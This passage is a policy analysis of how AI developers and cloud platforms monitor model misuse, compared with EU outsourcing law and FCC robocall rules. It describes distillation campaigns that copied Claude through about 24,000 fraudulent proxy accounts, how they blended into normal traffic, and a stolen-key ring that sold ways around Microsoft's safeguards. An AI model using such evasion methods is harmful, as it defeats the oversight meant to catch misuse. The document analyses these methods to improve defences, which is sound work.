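AWS has since stopped the transfer. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps all prompts and answers from the Fable models for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and Anthropic receives none. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access, but AWS carries it out.

Terms differ for other models on Bedrock. AWS keeps no traffic from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the account holder and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. The document describes no process for reporting suspected violations to the model's developer.

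Google's platform, formerly called Vertex AI, monitors Google's own models less closely than other developers' models. For most Google models, Google Cloud may log prompts after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models, Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs. To use Claude Fable 5, a customer must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud, which is consistent with the sharing requirement if Anthropic's tools read the logs where Google stores them.

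Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and Claude under opposite arrangements on its Foundry platform. It runs OpenAI's models itself and gives OpenAI no access to prompts or answers. Microsoft's software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by other software and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. For Claude, Microsoft states that Anthropic runs the model and is the "data processor", meaning that it handles data on the customer's behalf. InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer who expects German companies to approve OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, much more easily than Claude for this reason.

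| Service and model | Who keeps prompts | Who reviews them | Does the developer get prompts? | Can a customer have no data kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | AWS, all of them, up to 30 days | Software, then AWS staff | No | Selected customers, until the end of 2026 |
| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | AWS, flagged ones, up to 30 days | Software | No | Eligible customers, on request |
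| Google, most Google models | Google, after suspicious activity, up to 90 days | Software, then Google staff | Google is the developer | Master-agreement customers are exempt from abuse logging by default |
| Google, Claude Fable and the newest OpenAI models | Google, all of them, up to 30 days | Software from Google and the developer, then Google staff | Yes for Fable 5, through data sharing | With the developer's approval |
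| Microsoft, OpenAI models | Microsoft, a flagged sample | Software, then Microsoft staff | No | Approved customers |
| Microsoft, Claude Fable | Anthropic, 30 days | Software, then a few Anthropic reviewers | Yes, it runs the model | Selected customers, temporarily |

A buyer that sees only the cloud company's name therefore can't tell who is monitoring. The developer's knowledge also varies by platform. Anthropic can look for patterns of misuse in Fable traffic on Microsoft's platform, but on Amazon's it has to rely on AWS to find them.

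### When customers want no data kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes each prompt and answer as soon as it has processed the request. Classifiers can still score each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare requests over time or have staff read them afterwards. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review for OpenAI's models, but warns that detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

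Large, reputable customers are the most likely to get these exemptions. A well-known bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, but the exemption makes less sense if a thief has stolen the bank's login details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that Microsoft, as a customer, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the new 30-day retention rule.

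Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. The logs stay in a cloud account that the customer controls, Anthropic's software searches them for serious misuse, and flags go to the customer's security staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the logs. OpenAI introduced a similar policy on storage in August, according to The Stack. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention.

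Sending misuse warnings to the customer works well for a bank whose employee misbehaves or whose password leaks, because the bank wants to know. It also helps a dishonest customer, which would receive the warnings about its own misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic, which limits the damage during the temporary period. But it also says that some companies that build products on Claude may extend zero retention to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Each extension depends on the company granting it to choose its customers well.

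### Copying a model through proxy accounts

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Competitors can do the same with someone else's model, without stealing its weights, if they can collect enough answers. Each question they ask may look innocent.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's sales policy excludes all three, so they bought access from commercial proxy services.

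A proxy service of this kind resells access through thousands of accounts in false names. It spreads its customers' requests across these accounts, on both Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms, and replaces any that a provider closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with other customers' ordinary requests.

The accounts were hard to spot because they averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million across 24,000 accounts), which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then used internet addresses and other technical data to attribute each campaign to a company. Some partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic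 released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Later campaigns were larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese AI companies, according to The Hacker News (2026). ClawBeat's (2026) summary of that article attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign and adds that some companies bought records of users' conversations from resellers. If so, resellers can also sell the logs that could help detect misuse.

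Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that hold them back, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. But it describes its methods in some detail, and copying on this scale would leave traces in the records it says it used. The evidence on how much the copying helped is weaker, because the companies also do their own research.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. If that applied evenly to the Alibaba campaign reported in June, between 290,000 and 2.9 million exchanges would still get through, more than DeepSeek's whole campaign. Defences built into the model would work on any platform that hosts it. Comparing accounts works only for a firm that can see them, and when a proxy service uses several clouds, each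 cloud provider sees only part of its activity.

### Unofficial resellers and stolen accounts

Some people use unofficial resellers to copy a model, but others use them because the developer does not sell where they live or does not accept their means of payment. Researchers call these services "shadow APIs". An API is the connection through which one program uses another.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) is the first systematic audit of unofficial services that resell access to AI models. It tested three of these services against the official ones, comparing the quality of their answers and their behavior on safety tests. It also checked whether each model was the one advertised by using fingerprinting, which looks for patterns in the answers that are typical of a particular model. The resellers' services often behaved differently from the official ones, and some fingerprints were consistent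 with a reseller supplying a different model from the one it advertised.

Three services are too few to show how common such substitution is, but it matters for monitoring. If a reseller secretly answers with a cheaper model, the developer named on the reseller's website has no record of the request and cannot apply its safeguards. The user may also be sending private documents to a firm that nobody holds accountable.

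Resellers can also sell stolen access. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying account, to make content its rules forbid. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* says the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia that December. Its complaint alleges that they altered the service and resold access to others, along with instructions for bypassing Microsoft's safeguards.

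In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft divides the network's members into creators, providers and end users. Much of the content the network generated was sexual imagery of real people who had not consented. The alleged developers were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*. teiss reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

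Better identity checks would have done little here, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers who had presumably passed them. Only someone monitoring how the accounts were used could have noticed the misuse. Microsoft could revoke the stolen keys itself, but it took nearly five months to sue, and the other companies would have needed a warning long before then.

### What an operator of bare chips can tell

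An operator that rents out chips has much less information for detecting misuse, since it doesn't normally inspect customers' data. If it did, it would find mostly numbers in the chips' memory, and would have to work out which model was running and turn the numbers back into text.

Chip activity reveals little about what a model is writing, because the model does the same kind of calculation whether it is producing malicious software or explaining how to remove it. Activity patterns can hint at whether a customer is training a model or running one, and can show a sudden change in scale. An operator may also notice several accounts that share a payment card and start work at the same moment. None of this shows whether the customer trained on stolen answers, removed a model's safeguards or is running somebody else's weights.

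An operator can reasonably report usage on an unusual scale, false account details or links between accounts. Requiring it to judge content would end the confidentiality that lawful customers pay for, and would still catch little unless the operator ran classifiers on every customer's text. A customer running a model with published weights can also remove the safeguards, with no developer monitoring its use, and may be the only firm that can see the prompts.

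### Should the developer do the monitoring?

A developer that monitored its model on every platform could connect accounts that each platform sees separately. It also knows the model's weaknesses and can change its classifiers quickly when someone finds a new way past them. These are the main reasons Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform.

Customers have good reasons to object to sharing their prompts with the model's developer. A company's prompts may contain its source code or its patients' records, and some describe products that compete with the developer's. Sending them to another firm means new contracts, new security checks and a new place from which they could leak. European customers also worry about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. Keeping the data with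 Amazon, Google or Microsoft doesn't remove that risk, because they are American too, though sending it to Anthropic as well adds a second company that could receive such a demand.

The platform has an advantage in complying with local law and in knowing the customer. Microsoft's human reviewers for OpenAI models deployed in the European Economic Area work there, and Google stores its logs in the customer's chosen region. AWS is less strict about location. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS keeps the logs in the region where it processed the requests. The platform also has the customer's billing history and a contact at the company, which help its staff tell whether an odd request came from a hospital's research team or from an intruder.

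A sensible division would have the developer choose the classifiers while the platform keeps the text and decides what to do about accounts. The developer would receive a summary of each confirmed case, with technical details such as payment links and internet addresses so that it could compare activity across platforms. This would have preserved most of the evidence that exposed the copying campaigns, though the developer would need to see some prompts to recognise a new method. The platforms' published terms don't commit them to sending developers such reports. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud companies, other developers and the authorities.

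The main weakness of relying on a platform to watch for misuse is that it earns money from the accounts it would have to close. The developer also earns money from those accounts, but it has more to lose if its model causes a disaster than any one of several clouds that sell the model.

### The invented chain

When a customer uses a developer's model through a reseller, the company hosting the model keeps the logs, which show the reseller's name. The host can run classifiers on the customer's text but can't tell which of the reseller's customers wrote it. It would send any warning to the reseller, which could ignore it. The data center's landlord sees only how much power the host uses, so it can't help watch for misuse.

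The company hosting the model could require the reseller to attach a code to each request that stays the same for each customer. The reseller would keep the list of names. The host could then notice that one customer had sent 300 versions of a forbidden request, and block that code without closing the reseller's account. The reseller could cheat by giving one customer ten codes, or by opening several accounts with the host. The host might still catch this from shared payment details and similar prompts, and should make cheating a reason to end the contract. The model's developer would have to require all this in its contract with the host, since it has no contract with the reseller.

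O may also have records that would show D where its model is being copied. Suppose C collects answers from D's model through R and, also through R, rents O's chips to train a model on those answers. D might learn from O's reports that somebody is copying its model, but not where. O has records of both activities under one account. It has little reason to connect them unless D asks, and if the investigation shows that C's parent is Chinese, O may have to stop the rental or apply for a licence under the remote-access rule.

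If C runs a model with published weights on the rented chips instead of D's model, O has no prompts to log and D has no say. The questions R asked C before the sale may be the only check anyone makes on what C is doing.

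## How cloud and outsourcing law passes duties to subcontractors

European law already has detailed rules for work outsourced through chains of suppliers in two areas, personal data and the computer systems of financial firms. In both, one company stays answerable to the regulator for the whole job. It passes its duties to its supplier by contract, and a flow-down clause requires the supplier to impose the same duties on its own subcontractors.

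### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies usually split security work with customers under what they call the shared responsibility model, and the split depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server must update the operating system and protect its own data and logins, while one that only sends questions to a finished model has little to secure beyond its passwords, settings and questions.

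In 2019 an intruder copied records on about 106 million people that Capital One, an American bank, kept in Amazon's cloud. Capital One was responsible for configuring its firewall and had done so badly, and the intruder used it to obtain credentials that opened the bank's storage. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Two US senators argued that Amazon shared the blame because Google and Microsoft already had a defence against this kind of attack, but the regulator did not fine Amazon.

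If the intruder had instead found a flaw in the software that keeps Amazon's customers apart, Amazon would have had to repair it and might have owed the bank compensation. Capital One would still have had to explain to its regulator why it had trusted Amazon with the data, because dividing the security work under shared responsibility does not transfer the bank's legal duty.

### Personal data: controllers, processors and sub-processors

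Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the controller is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor is a firm that handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a firm that the processor brings in. For example, if a German hospital buys booking software from a Dublin company that stores the records with a cloud provider, the hospital is the controller, the Dublin company is the processor, and the cloud provider is the sub-processor.

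Article 28 of the GDPR links the three in four steps:

1. The hospital may use only a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. Their contract limits the processor to the hospital's instructions and lets the hospital audit it.
2. The processor needs the hospital's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce each change so that the hospital can object.
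3. The processor must impose the same data-protection duties on the sub-processor by contract.
4. If the sub-processor fails in those duties, the processor is fully liable to the hospital for the failure.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued *Opinion 22/2024* (2024) at Denmark's request to clarify how far down the chain of subcontractors a controller must look. Controllers must have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor readily available and check that each one can meet its obligations, according to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*. IAPP's *Controllers processors and subprocessors in chains* adds that a low risk can justify a lighter check but not skipping it. Controllers need not read every contract in the chain, and Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation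 of key GDPR concepts* describes this as a case-by-case decision.

Processors also have a security duty of their own, which a regulator can enforce directly. In March 2025 Britain's data regulator used the UK GDPR to fine Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after hackers entered the company's health-care systems through an account without multi-factor authentication.

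### Financial firms and their IT suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It mainly aims to keep their services running. A bank that buys IT services remains fully responsible to its supervisor and must keep a register of all its IT contracts. For services that support "critical or important functions", such as payments, it also needs audit rights and an exit plan for switching suppliers without interruption. DORA's definition of IT services includes "hardware as a service" (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*), so a bank that rents AI chips probably has to treat the chips' operator as an IT supplier.

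*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (European Commission, 2025) sets the conditions under which a bank's supplier may subcontract critical services. The bank must decide before signing the contract whether to allow subcontracting at all. It may allow this only if the supplier can name the subcontractors and has the staff to monitor them. The subcontractor must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does. The bank must also consider where the subcontractor and its parent company are located.

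Before making a material change, the supplier has to notify the bank and wait for the notice period to end. If the bank objects and the supplier goes ahead anyway, the bank can terminate the contract. The bank may use the supplier's assessment of a subcontractor, but remains responsible if that assessment is wrong.

In January 2025 the Commission rejected a draft article on monitoring the chain of subcontractors because it exceeded what DORA authorised, according to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*. Banks still have to identify the chain behind a critical service, but the rules direct them to focus on subcontractors whose failure would impair that service.

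Some suppliers are too large for any one bank to control, so DORA also lets regulators supervise them directly. The three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, used the banks' registers to find suppliers that many firms depended on and could not easily replace. They announced the designations in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

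The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and two data-centre landlords, Equinix and InterXion, but no neoclouds. Equinix acknowledges in *Inside the Ecosystem* (2026) that it is now under the authorities' direct scrutiny. The designation of the two landlords is the clearest precedent for regulating a landlord because of what its tenants' customers do in the building.

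The European Union gave the overseer power to demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including that a provider refrain from using a subcontractor outside the EU if the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk. A provider that withholds documents or blocks an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about half a percent of a year's turnover in total. The penalty does not apply to a provider that declines to follow a recommendation. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service, but that order applies to the customer rather than the provider.

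The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year. Failures attributable to third parties caused 29% of them, or roughly 980. About a third affected more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten. Cybersecurity incidents made up 10%.

When one supplier failure affects several banks, each bank reports it, so these figures don't represent 980 separate failures. "Third party" also includes other financial firms and infrastructure such as payment systems. The figures show how much banks depend on others, but not whether DORA is making them safer, because direct oversight had barely begun in 2025.

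Only about 3% of the incidents in the report led to any reported financial recovery. Many banks reported no costs, and about a third of the entries on recoveries were unusable, so the true share may be higher. Still, there is little sign that banks regularly collect compensation from suppliers.

Britain has a similar system. It has designated nine companies as critical third parties, beginning with four cloud providers in July 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Financial firms there remain responsible for managing risks from their own suppliers.

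### The AI Act and the compute host

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to what each company does with an AI system. The heaviest fall on the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses those duties but must cooperate with the new provider and share information (European Commission, *Article 25*). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

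Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation explaining each model's abilities and limits. This duty is already in force. The documentation must cover matters such as acceptable uses, the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration and the data used for training. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. If C, the customer in the invented chain, builds a product on D's model, D owes C this documentation even though O and R stand between them.

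A company that only rents out compute fits none of the Act's main roles because it does not develop the model, put it on the market or use it for its own purposes. It also falls outside the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The closest provision is Article 25(4), which requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) interprets this as covering input suppliers as well as the Act's named roles. Compute is arguably such a service. But the agreement covers the information and technical help the provider needs to comply, so it would not require O to identify C or monitor what C does.

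### Where the mechanism fails

Most cloud customers don't use their audit rights, because an inspection needs specialists and a small contract rarely justifies the cost. They rely on the cloud company's standard certificate instead. EU rules let banks share audits and use certificates, but banks may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical services. An audit that every customer relies on is still useful, but it is a single check, while the contracts appear to provide for thousands.

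A customer with little bargaining power may be answerable for contract terms it had little chance to change. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data-protection law in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why. The Supervisor directed its orders at the Commission and did not close the case until July 2025. A hospital or a small AI developer, with less bargaining power than the Commission, can also end up with an inadequate contract.

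Liability also shrinks further down the chain. Suppose D pays O €10 million a year and O pays L €1 million, and each contract caps damages at one year's fees. If L's guard lets in a thief who copies weights worth €500 million, D can recover at most €10 million from O. O can recover at most €1 million from L, even though L was at fault.

Each party usually has a contract only with the next one in the chain, so if O goes bankrupt, D can't normally enforce O's contract with L. The EU's standard clauses for data processors partly solve this problem by requiring the processor to give the controller certain rights in the subcontract. If the processor becomes insolvent or disappears, the controller can end the subcontract and tell the sub-processor to erase or return the data.

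Foreign courts and governments also limit enforcement. DORA's overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the other country's authority does not object. A critical provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the Union within 12 months of designation, or financial firms must stop using it. The subsidiary gives regulators a company to deal with, but not necessarily access to the people who run the machines. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would gain over American cloud providers. Private contracts are easier to enforce abroad, since courts in more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But an award orders payment long after the damage, and no court can undo the theft of model weights.

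### What carries over to D and O

Passing duties to subcontractors suits weight security best, because D hires O and O hires L. D has legal duties and can use its payments to O as leverage. The table applies the main terms of outsourcing law to that part of the chain.

| Term | What it would require | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | O gets D's approval for L and for any later landlord | O may have signed its lease years earlier |
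| Same duties passed down | O writes D's rules on guards and visitors into the lease | L may use the same guards for every tenant |
| Same access rights | D and its regulators may inspect L's building | L must grant the right, though D pays it nothing |
| Notice of changes | O tells D before it changes landlord or maintenance firm | D needs somewhere else to run its model |
| Liability for subcontractors | O pays D for L's failures | Caps may make the payment small |
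| Exit plan | O erases the weights and helps D move its service | D can't be sure that O has no other copy |

Unlike a bank's exit plan, which succeeds if payments continue, D's succeeds only if no usable copy stays behind. This is another reason for D to hold the encryption keys.

WilmerHale advises customers of unfinished data centres to agree in advance who bears the risk if an assumption about the site proves wrong. D should do the same for security. If O promises a separate network or a guarded room that does not exist yet, the contract should let D withhold the weights until it is in place.

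The GDPR already protects personal data on the same machines as the weights. If a German insurer uses D's model through R to summarise customers' letters, the insurer is the controller, R is usually its processor and O a sub-processor. R must pass the insurer's data-protection terms on to O and is liable to the insurer if O breaks them. European law therefore requires O to protect the letters, while O's duties to protect the weights depend on what D negotiated.

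Outsourcing law is a poorer model for customer checks because it passes duties from a buyer to its suppliers, and the buyer can enforce them by withholding payment. R is O's customer, so O would have to impose the duty on a firm that pays it. O can refuse to sell, but it would lose revenue, and unlike a bank it has no supervisor asking for a register of everyone further along the chain. R could also move to an operator that asks for less.

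## How telephone regulators make carriers answer for traffic they pass on

Like O, a phone carrier earns money from the firms that need checking, which are the smaller carriers whose calls it accepts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, still makes carriers answer for those firms. It mainly targets illegal robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded message and often try to defraud whoever picks up.

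Such a call usually passes through several companies. The caller buys service from an originating carrier, often a small firm that connects calls over the internet. That carrier hands the call to an intermediate carrier, which may hand it to another, and the terminating carrier rings the recipient's phone. Each later carrier bills the one before it and normally knows nothing about the caller. The number on the recipient's screen may not identify the caller either, because a caller can make it show somebody else's number, which is called spoofing.

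### Signing a call

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets a carrier vouch for the number shown. Most originating and terminating carriers had to adopt it by 30 June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes how it works:

1. The originating carrier considers what it knows about the caller and chooses a grade, A, B or C, known as the attestation.
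2. It puts the grade, the calling number and its own name into a short digital record, signs the record and attaches it to the call.
3. Intermediate carriers pass the record along.
4. The terminating carrier checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

| Grade | What the carrier vouches for | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | A company calling from a number the carrier gave it |
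| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number | A company calling from a number it got elsewhere |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call arriving from abroad |

The grade describes what the carrier knows, not whether the call is honest. A scammer who rents a number in his own company's name can properly receive an A.

A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls. The industry set up a governing body in 2018 to decide who may have one, according to the body's annual report (STI-GA, 2026). The body can also withdraw that permission. Since September 2025, a carrier that hires another firm to sign its calls has had to choose the grades itself and use its own certificate, so that its name stays on the calls.

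A carrier that sells wholesale to a reseller knows the reseller but has to rely on the reseller for information about the caller. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap" and believes that some callers use it to hide. The gap widens when one reseller sells to another.

### The database and the duty to know the carrier before

In April 2021 the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register of carriers. Every carrier that handles American calls, including resellers that own no equipment, must file its business details there, state whether it signs calls and explain how it keeps illegal calls off its network. The register had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). A carrier may accept calls directly only from firms whose filings appear in the register.

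Registration comes with two duties to make enquiries. An originating carrier must know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop them from making illegal calls. Every carrier must also take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the firm directly upstream is not using it to send a high volume of illegal traffic. This know-your-upstream-provider duty goes back only one step, so an intermediate carrier must ask what sort of company is bringing it calls but does not have to identify the caller.

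Concentrating on carriers is practical for the FCC because there are far fewer of them than phone connections. The United States had about 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, while the register listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. Each carrier deals directly with only some of those providers.

Foreign calls need extra rules because the FCC has little power over the companies that originate them. It therefore relies on the gateway carrier, the first firm in the United States to receive the call. The FCC (2022) requires gateways to file in the database, sign unsigned calls that show American numbers, and know the foreign firms that send them traffic. Foreign carriers must also be in the database if they send gateways calls that show American numbers. In April 2026 the FCC proposed fining Voxbeam Telecommunications for carrying traffic from a foreign provider that was not in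 the database. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023) also requires some other intermediate carriers to sign certain calls that reach them unsigned.

The most severe penalty is removal from the register. For most faulty filings, the FCC sends a notice and then an order giving the carrier 14 days to correct the filing or explain itself before the FCC removes it. If the FCC considers the violation wilful, it sends a single notice with 10 days to respond. Other carriers must refuse all calls from a removed carrier except emergency calls, and the removed carrier cannot file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus. When the FCC announced 14 removals in September 2026, it gave other carriers two days to start blocking calls (FCC, 2026).

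A removed carrier has no lawful way to connect to an American network, whereas a carrier that loses one wholesale contract can look for another. The threat of removal is therefore credible even against a firm with no assets worth fining.

### Tracing one call

The FCC has registered one consortium, the Industry Traceback Group, to find out where fraudulent calls come from, such as those from callers pretending to be the recipient's bank.

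The group sends his carrier the number called, the number shown and the time. The carrier finds the call in its records and names the wholesaler that delivered it. The group asks the wholesaler the same question, and it names a second wholesaler, which names a small internet carrier. The small carrier looks up the account and identifies the customer. Each firm has to reply within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026), so the four answers should take no more than four days. If the call arrived with its signature intact, the group can see at once which carrier signed it and may be able to skip the wholesalers.

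Each carrier needs only its own records to see who sent it a call. It finds the right entry by the call's number and time, so nobody has to listen to the call.

A trace can also end at a carrier that doesn't reply. The FCC treats this silence as a violation in itself, and blocked eight carriers for it on 13 November 2026. In June it removed SK Teleco, which had not responded adequately to 16 tracebacks. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that other carriers had received repeated warnings about SK Teleco through those tracebacks but kept taking its calls. A duty to know the carrier sending you calls does little if you can keep billing that carrier after learning it is bad.

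### Lingo Telecom

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters (9,581, according to the law firm Michalsons) received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. According to Perkins Coie, he wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, and chose to display the phone number of a well-known local political operative who was not involved. He hired Life Corporation, a Texas marketing firm, which sent the calls to Lingo Telecom, the originating carrier. Lingo told the FCC that it had transmitted 3,978 of them, according to CyberScoop. The difference between that figure and 9,581 remains unexplained.

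Lingo gave the calls an A-level attestation. According to Perkins Coie, Lingo relied on Life Corporation's promise that it identified its own customers and verified their numbers, some earlier checks on Life Corporation, and 16 years of doing business together. Lingo knew its customer, but it didn't know Kramer and had not checked whether anyone in the chain had a right to the number.

Tracing the calls was fairly quick. New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named Life Corporation and Lingo on 6 February, 16 days after the calls, but the primary was already over.

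In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed fining Lingo $2 million for the incorrect grades. Lingo settled that August for $1 million (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2024), or about $250 for each call it admitted carrying. It also agreed to give an A grade only to calls from numbers it had assigned itself, to verify customers and upstream carriers using independent records, and to accept traffic only from carriers that answer tracebacks (Telecompetitor, *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*).

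The FCC fined Kramer, who planned the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025, and he told reporters that he would not pay the fine. The FCC did not include Life Corporation, the middleman that had dealt with him, in the fines it proposed in May 2024. The carrier did pay; it had a business to protect and needed the regulator's permission to continue. Fining carriers may be an effective way to change their behaviour, though it did not make Kramer pay.

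### What the figures show

In December 2025, 44.4% of calls carried a signature when they arrived, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. TransNexus, which sells software to carriers, thinks many calls lose their signatures on older parts of the network that cannot transmit them. TNS, another supplier, found that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. Signing is therefore least common among the small carriers that it is most important to include.

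A signature is also less informative than it appears. TNS reports that 93% of the signed calls between the largest carriers had an A attestation. So did 89.4% of calls from the ten companies that TransNexus considered the most prolific sources of robocalls. The two figures cover different sets of calls, but if they are even roughly comparable, an A hardly helps a recipient's carrier tell good callers from bad ones.

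The FCC removed more than 1,400 filings between January 2025 and July 2026, nearly all in two orders in August 2025. One order removed 185 carriers that, according to the FCC, had each appeared in at least one traceback as the originating, gateway or unresponsive carrier. The other removed 1,203 of the 2,411 carriers that the FCC had warned in December 2024, because they lacked required information. Most removals were therefore for bad paperwork, and some of those companies may have carried few or no illegal calls.

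The consortium completes a few thousand tracebacks a year, while Americans receive billions of automated calls. Because the consortium chooses which calls to trace, the results can identify repeat offenders but can't show what share of all calls is illegal.

Annual complaints to the FCC fell 59% from 333,146 in 2018 to 135,268 in 2023, then rose 18% to 159,804 in 2024, according to In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. The magazine credits enforcement for the long decline, which is plausible, but carriers also began blocking more calls in those years, many scammers moved to text messages, and some people may have stopped complaining. The Federal Trade Commission's latest figures show about 40,000 more complaints a month than the 2024 average, according to National Law Review.

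The register may be unreliable. Public Interest Network (2025), a consumer group, found that fewer phone companies reported having fully installed STIR/SHAKEN than a year earlier. Two of the largest had gone from reporting complete installation to reporting none. The group suggests that some companies may have merged with firms that lacked it or bought equipment that did not support it. Alternatively, the earlier filings may have been wrong, and companies corrected them after the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for false information. If so, the penalty improved accuracy more than four years of asking firms to certify that their filings were true.

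### New rules in 2025 and 2026

That penalty took effect in February 2026, along with a requirement to recertify each filing by 1 March every year (Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*). That month, the FCC reminded mobile resellers, which sell service on other companies' networks, that they must also file and answer tracebacks.

The larger changes are still proposals. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined. Because so few carriers were responsible, the FCC concluded that some were choosing to overlook illegal calls. One commenter wrote that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity".

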